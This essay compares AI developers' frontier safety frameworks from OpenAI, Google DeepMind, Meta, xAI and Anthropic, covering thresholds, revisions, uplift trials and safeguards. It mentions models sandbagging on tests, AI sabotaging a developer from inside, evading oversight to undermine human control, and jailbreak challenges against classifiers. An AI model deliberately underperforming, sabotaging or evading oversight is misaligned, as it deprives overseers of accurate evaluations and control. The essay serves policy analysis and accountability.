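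An unidentified danger can't meet the criteria, since nobody can measure it or trace how it would cause harm. Mowshowitz considers the end of the old search for "unknown unknowns" a serious loss, because OpenAI's new method is to wait until a danger becomes known and then revise the framework. Stein-Perlman is glad the search is gone. He says it never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it anyway.

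The criteria look least consistent when applied to AI self-improvement, which stayed on the main list. OpenAI seems to have applied them more loosely to self-improvement than to extreme persuasion. It says a rapid acceleration in AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences" and could leave its oversight unable to keep up. That is a good reason to track self-improvement, but the path from it to thousands of deaths is no clearer than the path from extreme persuasion, and the harm need not be instantaneous.

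### When a rival releases first

Version 2 also added the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival releases a less protected system. Before using it, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that such a release has happened. It must then meet the three conditions on overall risk, public acknowledgement and staying more protective than the rival, and share information to support the last one.

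The clause applies only if a rival has released a similar model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI may lower its own protections only to a level still above the rival's. Goldman and Kahn summarised it more broadly, as a willingness to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and the AI critic Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure really governs OpenAI's decisions.

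Stein-Perlman defends the clause. If safeguards become pointless because the same help is available elsewhere, he would rather OpenAI say so publicly, and he thinks the clause may make that easier. But he doesn't trust the company to remain more protective. Mowshowitz also sees some good incentives, since OpenAI would be announcing that a competitor had behaved recklessly. He would require it to name the competitor, and suggests that an outside party confirm that OpenAI's protections include all of the rival's and more. Otherwise, two companies could each declare the other reckless.

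If a rival has no safeguards, OpenAI could keep its promise to stay above that rival by adding a single filter. The condition on overall risk is a stricter limit, but OpenAI alone judges whether that condition is met. A rival's behaviour can also affect the decision through the Safety Advisory Group, which must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The text does not require OpenAI to announce that a competitor's release has influenced this ordinary judgment.

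### Whether OpenAI fitted the new rules to its models

OpenAI published the five criteria together with the list they produced, so there is no proof that the criteria came first. At least one criterion came from Meta, which is modest evidence that OpenAI didn't tailor them to fit the list. Still, outsiders could not reliably reproduce the list from the text. Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman, both experienced readers of these documents, disagree about whether persuasion belongs on it.

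The timing of some changes looks suspicious. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them. Persuasion fits that description, since OpenAI's models had reached medium and the next level would have required extra safeguards before release. But the gap between medium (as persuasive as an op-ed) and the next level (a country-wide change agent) is large, and there is no sign that a model was about to cross it. The baseline for AI self-improvement is harder to defend. A model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Mowshowitz observes that with a 2021 baseline, like the one in biology, models would already have been very close to the threshold. OpenAI did not explain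 the later date. Stein-Perlman thinks the threshold is low enough anyway, because models below it don't frighten him.

Some of the loosening may have matched the rules to what OpenAI was already doing. In the full 2023 text in AGORA, OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations and that it would test versions of its models trained specifically for misuse. Version 2 calls for testing a model that rarely refuses, and mentions further training mainly for cases where users could do it themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" with the change to testing, though he was glad overall to see an update. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had ignored both promises, and he calls the new position on audits "weaker but more honest". That position is more honest, but the revision also removed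 two specific promises that outsiders could have held OpenAI to.

OpenAI kept biology on its list of risks and built the safeguards, which is the best evidence that it didn't simply remove the categories that could hold up its releases. Biology was the one most likely to burden the next ones. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and three months later, in July 2025, it began treating a model as High in biology. The 2023 rule would probably have allowed the same release, since a model trained to refuse would have shown less risk when retested. But this first High model was also the first to need a judgment on whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI had chosen that wording when it already expected to have to apply it.

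## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: three ways to draw the line

OpenAI describes dangerous capabilities in words, and its leaders decide when a model fits the description. Google DeepMind does the same but adds a warning meant to trigger before a model reaches that point. Meta starts with a possible catastrophe and works back to what a model would have to contribute to it. For ten months, xAI, which makes the Grok models, set numerical limits on test results. To meet them, a model had to lie in fewer than half the cases on a named test and answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of dangerous questions.

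### Google's critical levels and the alarm below them

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets capability thresholds called critical capability levels. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Like OpenAI, Google uses a fixed baseline, in its case a world without generative AI. It has similar levels for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped. Two more levels cover AI research. A model reaches the higher one if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

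Models improve between tests, so a developer that checked only for the critical level might discover months late that a model had passed it. When it launched the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test often enough to have warning before a model reached a critical level. It now gets that warning from alert thresholds, which it sets "marginally earlier" than the critical levels.

How much earlier the alert must come depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. Suppose, hypothetically, that the critical level corresponds to solving 80% of a set of hacking tasks, that models gain 5 percentage points a month, and that Google tests every three months. A model could gain 15 points between tests, so the alert has to be set at 65% or lower. If the rate of progress doubles, Google must either lower the alert to 50% or test every six weeks. The framework allows both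 responses.

Google can also raise an alert threshold. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually centred on safeguards. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This can be a legitimate correction, since an alert threshold is supposed to be just below the critical level, and one that a model reaches while still far from that level was set too low. But a company that only wanted to avoid an alert could give the same explanation. The framework doesn't include the value of any alert threshold, so readers couldn't tell from it if one had changed.

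### Gemini 3.1 Pro sets off the alarm

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as had its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, the subject of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). According to the newer model's card, quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro but didn't provide the uplift that the critical level requires. Google released the model and said it was continuing to deploy mitigations.

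Under the current framework, Google still deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of Google's capability levels, even if it has set off an alert. If Google had placed Gemini 3.1 Pro at the critical level, the current rules would require a safety case (a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough), and an internal body would have to accept it before release.

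Nearly everything therefore depends on the finding that the uplift was too small, and outsiders have little to check it against. A model reaches the critical level for cyber if it provides "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm at severe scale, but Google doesn't say how much uplift is sufficient or how many deaths or dollars count as severe. Google may well be right about both models. Successive models have set off the alert without reaching the critical level, which is what would happen if the safety margin were working. It would also happen if a company kept raising its idea of "sufficient" as its models improved. In Google's design, the step from test result to critical level leaves the most room for choice.

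Google has some freedom at the later steps too. It recommends a level of security against theft for each critical level, but it may keep its existing security if that matches what others apply to similar models. When it judges the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider whether rivals offer similar models with few safeguards. Unlike OpenAI's clause on rivals, Google's framework doesn't require a public announcement. It identifies the people who decide only as "the appropriate governance function". According to one review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April update improved the framework overall, but it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

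### When the safety report appears

Even a clear rule doesn't help outsiders if they see the test results long after the release. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report, while promoting it as its most capable model yet. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

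By 9 May, Google had published a short document, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which promised one detailed technical report per family of models, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Google had a reasonable case for waiting, since a preview keeps changing and a long report on the March version might soon be out of date. But a preview poses much the same risk as a finished product if the same people can use it. If the full report waits for general availability, the developer can postpone it by keeping the "preview" label. Google's current framework would not settle the dispute, because it requires the company to assess a new frontier model before its first wide release but sets no date for publishing the results.

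Google published much fuller documentation for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google was giving the model first to a select group of cyber defenders. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), from the same month, is more than 90 pages long and covers outside testing in all three areas of misuse. Its section on weapons also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly.

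The assessment of harmful manipulation takes up about eleven pages, compared with two for the equivalent part on cyber. Google still calls the critical level for manipulation exploratory, but its attempt to assess manipulation weakens the argument that nobody can test persuasion before release.

Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated. The lower of its two critical levels for research requires AI progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so the finding addresses that criterion in almost the same words. But the best evidence for the finding is Google's own record of how fast its research moves. Google defends using this evidence by arguing that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. That is a sensible reason to trust the data, but it doesn't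 help people outside Google check the conclusion.

### Meta and the word "uniquely"

Meta starts with a list of catastrophes to prevent, describes threat scenarios that could cause each one, and then assesses what a model would add. One catastrophe is the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with little or moderate skill, which could happen if, for example, a small cell learned to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta argues that rules based on catastrophes should last longer because the catastrophes will stay much the same while models' abilities keep changing.

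In its 2025 framework, Meta defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. According to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critical summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, if a model gave significant uplift, Meta would add safeguards before releasing it. Meta would stop development if the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe and the company couldn't reduce the danger.

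But a model can stop being unique without becoming any safer. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack without AI and a 10% chance with help from Meta's model. If no other model can provide that help, Meta's model uniquely adds 9 percentage points. If a rival then releases an equally helpful model, removing either one would leave the group's chance at 10%. Neither model would uniquely enable the attack, although together they would still add 9 points.

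The test has some merit, because a refusal protects nobody if the same help is available elsewhere. But a rival model with good safeguards shouldn't count, because it wouldn't give that help. It also matters whether the rival developer can still restrict its model. A company that runs its model as a service can add safeguards later, which would make Meta's model unique again. If the company has published its model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw it, and the test is permanently weaker. OpenAI has to invoke its clause, whereas Meta's 2025 test would have relaxed automatically as the rest of the industry improved.

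Meta has since replaced that framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which fixes most of this problem. A model is now High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whether or not other models could do the same. Meta lists a catastrophe only if people can't currently bring it about without general-purpose AI, so rival models are no longer part of the baseline.

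Meta still applies the "uniquely enable" test in one of the two routes to the Critical level, which covers models whose risk it can't mitigate in the planned release. As rivals improve, fewer models will become Critical by this route, but those that don't can still be High and need safeguards before release. The other route covers models that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe while still in development. Meta will continue developing a Critical model only if safeguards reduce its risk to the lowest tier, "moderate or lower". Oddly, it promises to protect a Critical model from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but doesn't qualify its promise for High models this way.

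The second version also sets numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, Meta first gives the model simple hacking challenges and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. This test is stricter than it sounds because, if the attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 13% chance of success on each one to have a 75% chance of solving a challenge at least once (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally High, and Meta won't release it in that form until it has completed harder tests. One way for a model to be confirmed as High is to break into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off standard defences.

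Meta's example release criteria for biology are less reassuring. They require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks on its safeguards. Meta says it may raise these figures for more dangerous models, but it doesn't explain why a model that gives unsafe answers 60% of the time when its safeguards are attacked would no longer contribute substantially to a biological attack.

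Meta's discretion is now greatest when it decides what evidence shows a substantial contribution. It has no fixed set of tests for every model, and it doesn't publish all the steps in its threat scenarios. Its Chief AI Officer oversees the whole assessment and approves the release.

### xAI's pass marks

xAI's numbers began as placeholders. A draft from xAI (2025) in February 2025 gave the threshold for a virology test as "X% (e.g. 15%)", beside an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists. xAI planned to choose its tests and thresholds later. In July, Nolan (2025) reported that the company had released its Grok 4 model without a system card, though it said it had run internal tests. The final cut-offs came on 20 August in a *Risk Management Framework* from xAI (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which reports test results for the model customers were already using, has the same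 date.

xAI set two conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI developed with SecureBio.
- Its dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test.

The virology test stayed in the framework, but without a threshold. A model of any ability can meet both conditions by refusing dangerous questions and not lying too often, so neither is a capability threshold.

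Inspect Evals' *MASK* describes a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. The tester first asks a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then repeats it while pressuring the model to lie. For example, the tester might ask whether a company's product has a known fault, then ask again after telling the model to answer as the company's spokesman. If the model acknowledges the fault the first time and denies it the second, that counts as a lie. Comparing the answers separates dishonesty from ignorance, because a model that gives the same wrong answer both times hasn't contradicted its beliefs.

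xAI tracks dishonesty because it thinks that a tendency to deceive could make it more likely that humans lose control of an AI system. That is plausible, but the link to this test is thin. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A model that plays along with a dishonest instruction is behaving very differently from one that hides its plans from its developers. Even if MASK measured the right thing, xAI gave no reason to think that a model that lies 49% of the time is safe enough to release and one that lies 51% of the time isn't.

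The 1-in-20 limit is more clearly connected to harm, since fewer dangerous answers should mean less help for attackers. But the risk also depends on how the safeguards fail. If each attempt at a dangerous question has an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who tries 20 phrasings has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. If the safeguards always block the same 95% of questions, rephrasing doesn't help, and the danger depends on which questions are in the other 5%.

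A later change also suggests that xAI didn't derive the cut-offs from an estimate of harm. In August 2025, it focused on events that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December, xAI (2025) adopted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but it left both cut-offs unchanged.

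Under its design, xAI has almost all its discretion at the start, when it picks the test and the cut-off. Publishing the cut-offs in August is a problem because xAI had already released and tested Grok 4. It may have settled on them privately before then, but outsiders can't treat them as criteria fixed before the result.

Even with a fixed threshold, a developer has some freedom in how it runs the test. In April 2026, while the rule still referred to MASK, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) described testing on "a modified version" of that benchmark. Modifying a test can make it harder or easier, so a score below 50% on the modified version wouldn't necessarily meet the rule.

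Two months later xAI dropped the rule. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June contains no cut-offs and names no tests. xAI now compares each risk with tiers that it doesn't publish, and makes the final decision by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", so it is harder to tell what result would stop a release. xAI doesn't explain the change, though much of the new text follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new version is in some ways more candid about the danger. In 2025 xAI wrote that its models were worse than a human professional at offensive hacking, and it now writes that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful uplift.

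xAI still runs the honesty test. It published xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August and corrected the MASK results five days later. But no published score now obliges it to hold a model back.

### What a number gains and loses

Anyone with the results could have applied xAI's 2025 rule without interpreting words like "substantially" or "sufficient". A dishonesty rate of 52% would have failed, whatever the company thought of the model. But a numerical threshold is also easy to meet without making a model much safer. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that 1,000 of the test's scenarios are public, so a developer could train a model on them. It also reports that simply instructing models to be honest improved honesty by about 12%. xAI gives Grok a similar instruction, which may also make the model more honest in ordinary use, but another company building on Grok might leave the instruction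 out.

Google's descriptions are harder to game in this way. One of the lower levels it added in April covers a model so aware of its situation and so good at avoiding basic oversight that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Training a model to pass one test wouldn't rule this out, because Google would still have to consider any other evidence that the model could do it. But outsiders who disagreed with Google's judgment would have no score to cite.

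Meta's cybersecurity rule combines the two approaches better than either of the other companies does. Meta must treat a model that scores at least 75% on the simple challenges as High until harder, more realistic tests show otherwise, so the model has to wait for those results. The weakness is that a model below 75% needs no realistic test. If the simple challenges miss a dangerous skill, Meta will clear the model on its score alone.

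Published numbers also make it easier to see when a developer changes its rules. When xAI dropped its cut-offs, anyone could compare its December and June documents and see what it had removed. Google could raise an alert threshold, or expect more uplift before calling a model critical, without changing its framework.

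## Claude Opus 4 and the security rule changed before its release

Anthropic loosened a security requirement in its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025, according to the policy's public change log. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that requirement. It gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards than any earlier Claude model, although it had not found that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Those safeguards count against the view of some critics, who took the loosened requirement as confirmation that a safety framework gives way as soon as it interferes with a release.

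### What the third level required

The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level has a deployment standard, which limits misuse by users, and a security standard, which protects the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters or monitoring. Until Opus 4, every Anthropic model was at ASL-2. Anthropic trained these models to refuse dangerous requests and secured their weights well enough to stop most opportunistic thieves.

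ASL-3 is much more demanding. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company must show that its safeguards are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous abilities and that it is "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal the weights. Those attackers include criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but not states that target Anthropic specifically or the ten or so other groups with comparable resources.

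Anthropic must apply both ASL-3 standards to a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and then use them. The baseline is what those people could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

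Since a revision in October 2024, the policy has dealt with this uncertainty by requiring Anthropic to make the case that a model is far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic can't, it must act as though the model has crossed it. The revision also removed the tests that earlier versions had specified in advance. Anthropic argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve each one beforehand. The change left Anthropic to decide what evidence would be clear enough to show that a model was below the threshold.

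### The change of 14 May

Anthropic knew well before May that the ASL-3 standards would soon apply. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2 but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to put its next top model under ASL-3, even if it hadn't yet determined that the model needed those protections.

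Anthropic then revised the policy twice. On 31 March, version 2.1 added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time Anthropic was developing models at the level below. Anthropic said this commitment added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and expanded the group of insiders the security standard doesn't cover, from only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders".

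Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. Suppose an engineer who works on the servers that run Claude decides to copy the weights and sell them. The old wording required Anthropic to be highly protected against her, unless she was both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The new wording drops that requirement. Anthropic must still protect the weights from a recruiter or an accountant who can't get access to those servers, but they would find the theft much harder anyway.

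Anthropic's version history calls this "a minor revision". The changelog gives two reasons, one for each kind of danger that triggers the security standard. For weapons, Anthropic worries about many people getting an unguarded model, which it thinks is more likely through a universal jailbreak (one that works across many dangerous questions) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they don't change the risk much. For the automation of AI research, Anthropic expects the danger to come from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

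The argument about weapons is reasonable. A novice who wants to make a pathogen is unlikely to know a corrupt Anthropic engineer, and can search for a jailbreak online. But a theft is worse than a jailbreak, because Anthropic can't recall stolen weights, while it can fix a jailbreak once it finds out about it. Anthropic itself warns in its activation report that stolen weights would allow the persistent, unrestricted use that is central to its threat model. Someone who steals a model for money could also pass it on to many people who couldn't have stolen it themselves.

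Critics also pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many employees have or can request the access in question, so outsiders can't tell whether the exclusion covers a handful of people or most of the technical staff. They added that the standard is still meant to stop criminal hackers, who often get in by taking over an employee's account. A company that can't stop a dishonest engineer may therefore struggle to stop a hacker using an engineer's password and laptop.

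Anthropic did build protections against people with access. Under the new controls, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. So the revision may have changed what Anthropic had to prove more than what it did to protect the weights. The revision still matters because outsiders can hold Anthropic to the standard.

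### Whether Anthropic met the old wording

The most serious suspicion is that Anthropic changed the text because its security didn't meet the old standard. No direct evidence supports this. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or learned from a late security review that it needed them. The policy allows interim measures that give the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. But in the changelog, Anthropic argues only that the old protection was unnecessary, and doesn't say that it had that protection in place.

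Anthropic's record offers some evidence on both sides. In October 2024 it disclosed several small breaches of its first policy, including finishing a round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic elicitation techniques. A company that disclosed a three-day delay might also be expected to disclose a gap in its security. However, Anthropic responded to the delay by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Its explanation may well have been correct, but this was another requirement it relaxed after finding it hard to meet.

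The May revision mattered more than a minor change to a footnote should. That November, Habryka (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold copies of Claude's weights in their data centres. If an executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, its staff could physically access the machines. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, so Habryka concluded that it was probably breaking its policy.

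Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. According to Habryka, Clinton then added that the 14 May change answered the concern because it had excluded sophisticated insiders. A second Anthropic employee said the revision put this threat out of scope. On their reading, an "insider" can be someone who works for another company.

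The text gives that reading little support. The footnote that defines insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and corporate espionage teams appear separately in the same list. Several people with security experience had told Habryka, when he asked, that they took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that readers would expect the excluded group to be 50 to 100 people, while the broader definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000. The second employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and cited a US government definition of insider threats that he thought supported his reading. He agreed to push for clearer wording.

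Habryka complained that Anthropic was keeping a different security promise from the one it had written down. He didn't think the company was being reckless, and had long considered its security promises unrealistically ambitious. The dispute arose because the policy didn't define one word precisely enough, and a sentence about cloud providers would have settled it. Even so, the Anthropic employee concluded that such a detailed policy was probably a mistake, because nobody can know in advance which details will matter.

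### The trial with and without Claude

The evidence on biological weapons is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. In most tests for this threshold, a model answers questions, but Anthropic also ran a trial that measured uplift directly. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with such a trial.

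Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a version of Claude that had extended reasoning and research tools but no safeguards. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting firms, and staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

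Anthropic judged the result mainly by the ratio between the average scores. A ratio of 2.8 or less would mean the risk was acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Anthropic left undecided what a ratio between 2.8 and 5 would mean.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
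| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Opus 4 was therefore below the lower cut-off, so its risk was acceptable by Anthropic's own number. But the company decided that the result was too close to the cut-off to rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. That was the right reading of such a small trial. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8. In a group of eight, one person scoring 20 percentage points lower would have caused that difference.

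The upper cut-off was much less useful because the control group scored 25%. Even if every assisted participant had produced a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a rise of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to meet, since the largest possible rise was 75. With that control score, the trial could show that a model was below the threshold or be inconclusive, but it could not show that a model had crossed the threshold.

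A score of 63% is a grade for a written plan and doesn't mean that 63% of attackers would succeed. Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic says such trials are much less demanding than real conditions, in which an attacker must also obtain materials, work at a laboratory bench and keep going for months. It still used a similar cut-off, to be conservative. Deloitte had updated its marking scheme since the previous round and rescored Sonnet 3.7 at a ratio of 1.53, which gives some reason to doubt how stable the grading was.

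Outsiders also cannot tell when Anthropic chose 2.8 and 5, because it published them in the same document as the results. But if it had chosen them after seeing the scores, it would have had little reason to pick a cut-off that cleared Opus 4 and then refuse to rely on it.

### Why Opus 4 moved up and Sonnet 4 didn't

Anthropic ran several other tests for the same threshold, and they disagreed with one another.

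| Test | Result that would cause concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | At least the expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | As good as experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Laboratory skills, four tasks | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close to human level |
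| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A workable design that passes several screening methods | Not achieved | Not achieved |

The test results for Opus 4 were mixed, and Anthropic gave more weight to the worrying ones, as its burden of proof required. Opus 4 exceeded the upper cut-off on one of the long virology tasks, and Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process. Other results could have supported keeping Opus 4 at ASL-2. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on weapons knowledge, scored below the human level on one laboratory task and failed to evade DNA screening.

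Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4. The model scored in the middle range on both long virology tasks, and Anthropic's method calls for further evaluation of scores in that range. Anthropic noted that the model was below the level that would rule it in, but the relevant cut-off for clearing a model was 50%, and Sonnet 4 was above that on both tasks. Sonnet 4 also beat the expert average on the image questions, though so did Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic considered that test too easy to be informative.

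The other evidence was the uplift ratio of 1.70 and Deloitte's opinion that Sonnet 4 was much like Sonnet 3.7. The ratio is well below 2.8, but Anthropic measured it on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the one it released. Anthropic planned more testing and didn't expect the result to change its decision. It may have been right about Sonnet 4, but an outsider applying the policy strictly could reasonably have said that Anthropic hadn't yet ruled out the danger.

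The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, made both decisions. They had a report from the team that ran the tests and a critique from a separate internal team. Anthropic gave them the highest score that any version of each model reached during training, which guards against judging a model by a version that happened to do badly.

### What the precaution required and cost

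Anthropic said in its release announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. This makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was. The policy required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic couldn't show was far enough below the threshold. Once Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the danger from Opus 4, releasing the model at ASL-2 would have broken the rule.

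Anthropic went further than its policy required when it decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards before it had the results for Opus 4. It wanted them ready before they became mandatory, with time to find their flaws. Preparing early also left Anthropic freer to be cautious, because with the safeguards already built, it could treat the uplift result as too close to call without delaying the launch.

Anthropic added classifiers that block dangerous biological requests to Opus 4, and dangerous answers from it, in real time. It also introduced more than 100 new security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are so large that copying them at the limited speed would give security staff time to notice.

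Anthropic has not published a total cost for these measures. It described the extra computation for the classifiers as "moderate" and accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate scientists. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of its employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected under the standard. The company reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's 2026 policy commits it to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do.

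Whether the safeguards met the deployment standard depends on what "robust" means. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets it as a duty to find the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in their way. The report acknowledges stricter interpretations, such as guarding against every route, but rejects them as out of proportion to their benefits. Anthropic was open about this choice, but made it in the same document that certified that the company had met the standard.

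The evidence for significant obstacles is fairly good. In a public challenge with an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got past the defences on the first of eight chemical-weapons questions, but only four managed all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work. The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller, covered biology instead and aimed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or at most 73 days a year.

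Anthropic argues that an attacker would need help over weeks or months, and that it would probably fix each jailbreak quickly. But a patient attacker could wait for the next jailbreak and continue. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards to reduce a model's risk to a described level. Anthropic's standard of "significant obstacles" doesn't specify such a level, and a different company could have judged the same safeguards insufficient.

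### Whether one account explains both decisions

The insider revision does badly on three of the four questions for detecting a fitted rule. Anthropic changed the criterion after it had decided to launch a model under it, outsiders who read the new text disagree with the company about whom it covers, and there is no sign that the revised clause made Anthropic do anything it wouldn't have done otherwise. The revision does better on the fourth question, because Anthropic's stated reason for it doesn't depend on Opus 4. Novices were no more likely to recruit an Anthropic engineer in October 2024, when the narrower exclusion was in force. So Anthropic could have made the change months earlier, when nobody would have suspected it of changing the rule to allow a launch.

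The activation of ASL-3 looks much better. Anthropic had published the rule about unclear evidence seven months before the release, although it may have chosen the cut-offs later. An outsider with the test results would probably have reached the same verdict on Opus 4, though perhaps not on Sonnet 4. The rule also seems to have affected what the company built. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from 2026, gives the ASL-3 deployment standard as an example of how the policy had pushed the company to develop stronger safeguards. That is Anthropic's own assessment, but it is unlikely to have built the classifiers and vetted exempt customers for convenience.

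Anthropic's threat model can account for both decisions. If the main danger is a novice with a jailbreak, it makes sense to spend heavily on classifiers and worry less about engineers. Anthropic gave this reasoning in the changelog and the safeguards report, and it is more than an excuse, because the company spent accordingly. The reasoning explains why Anthropic would consider the exclusion harmless, but it doesn't explain why the company needed the exclusion that week.

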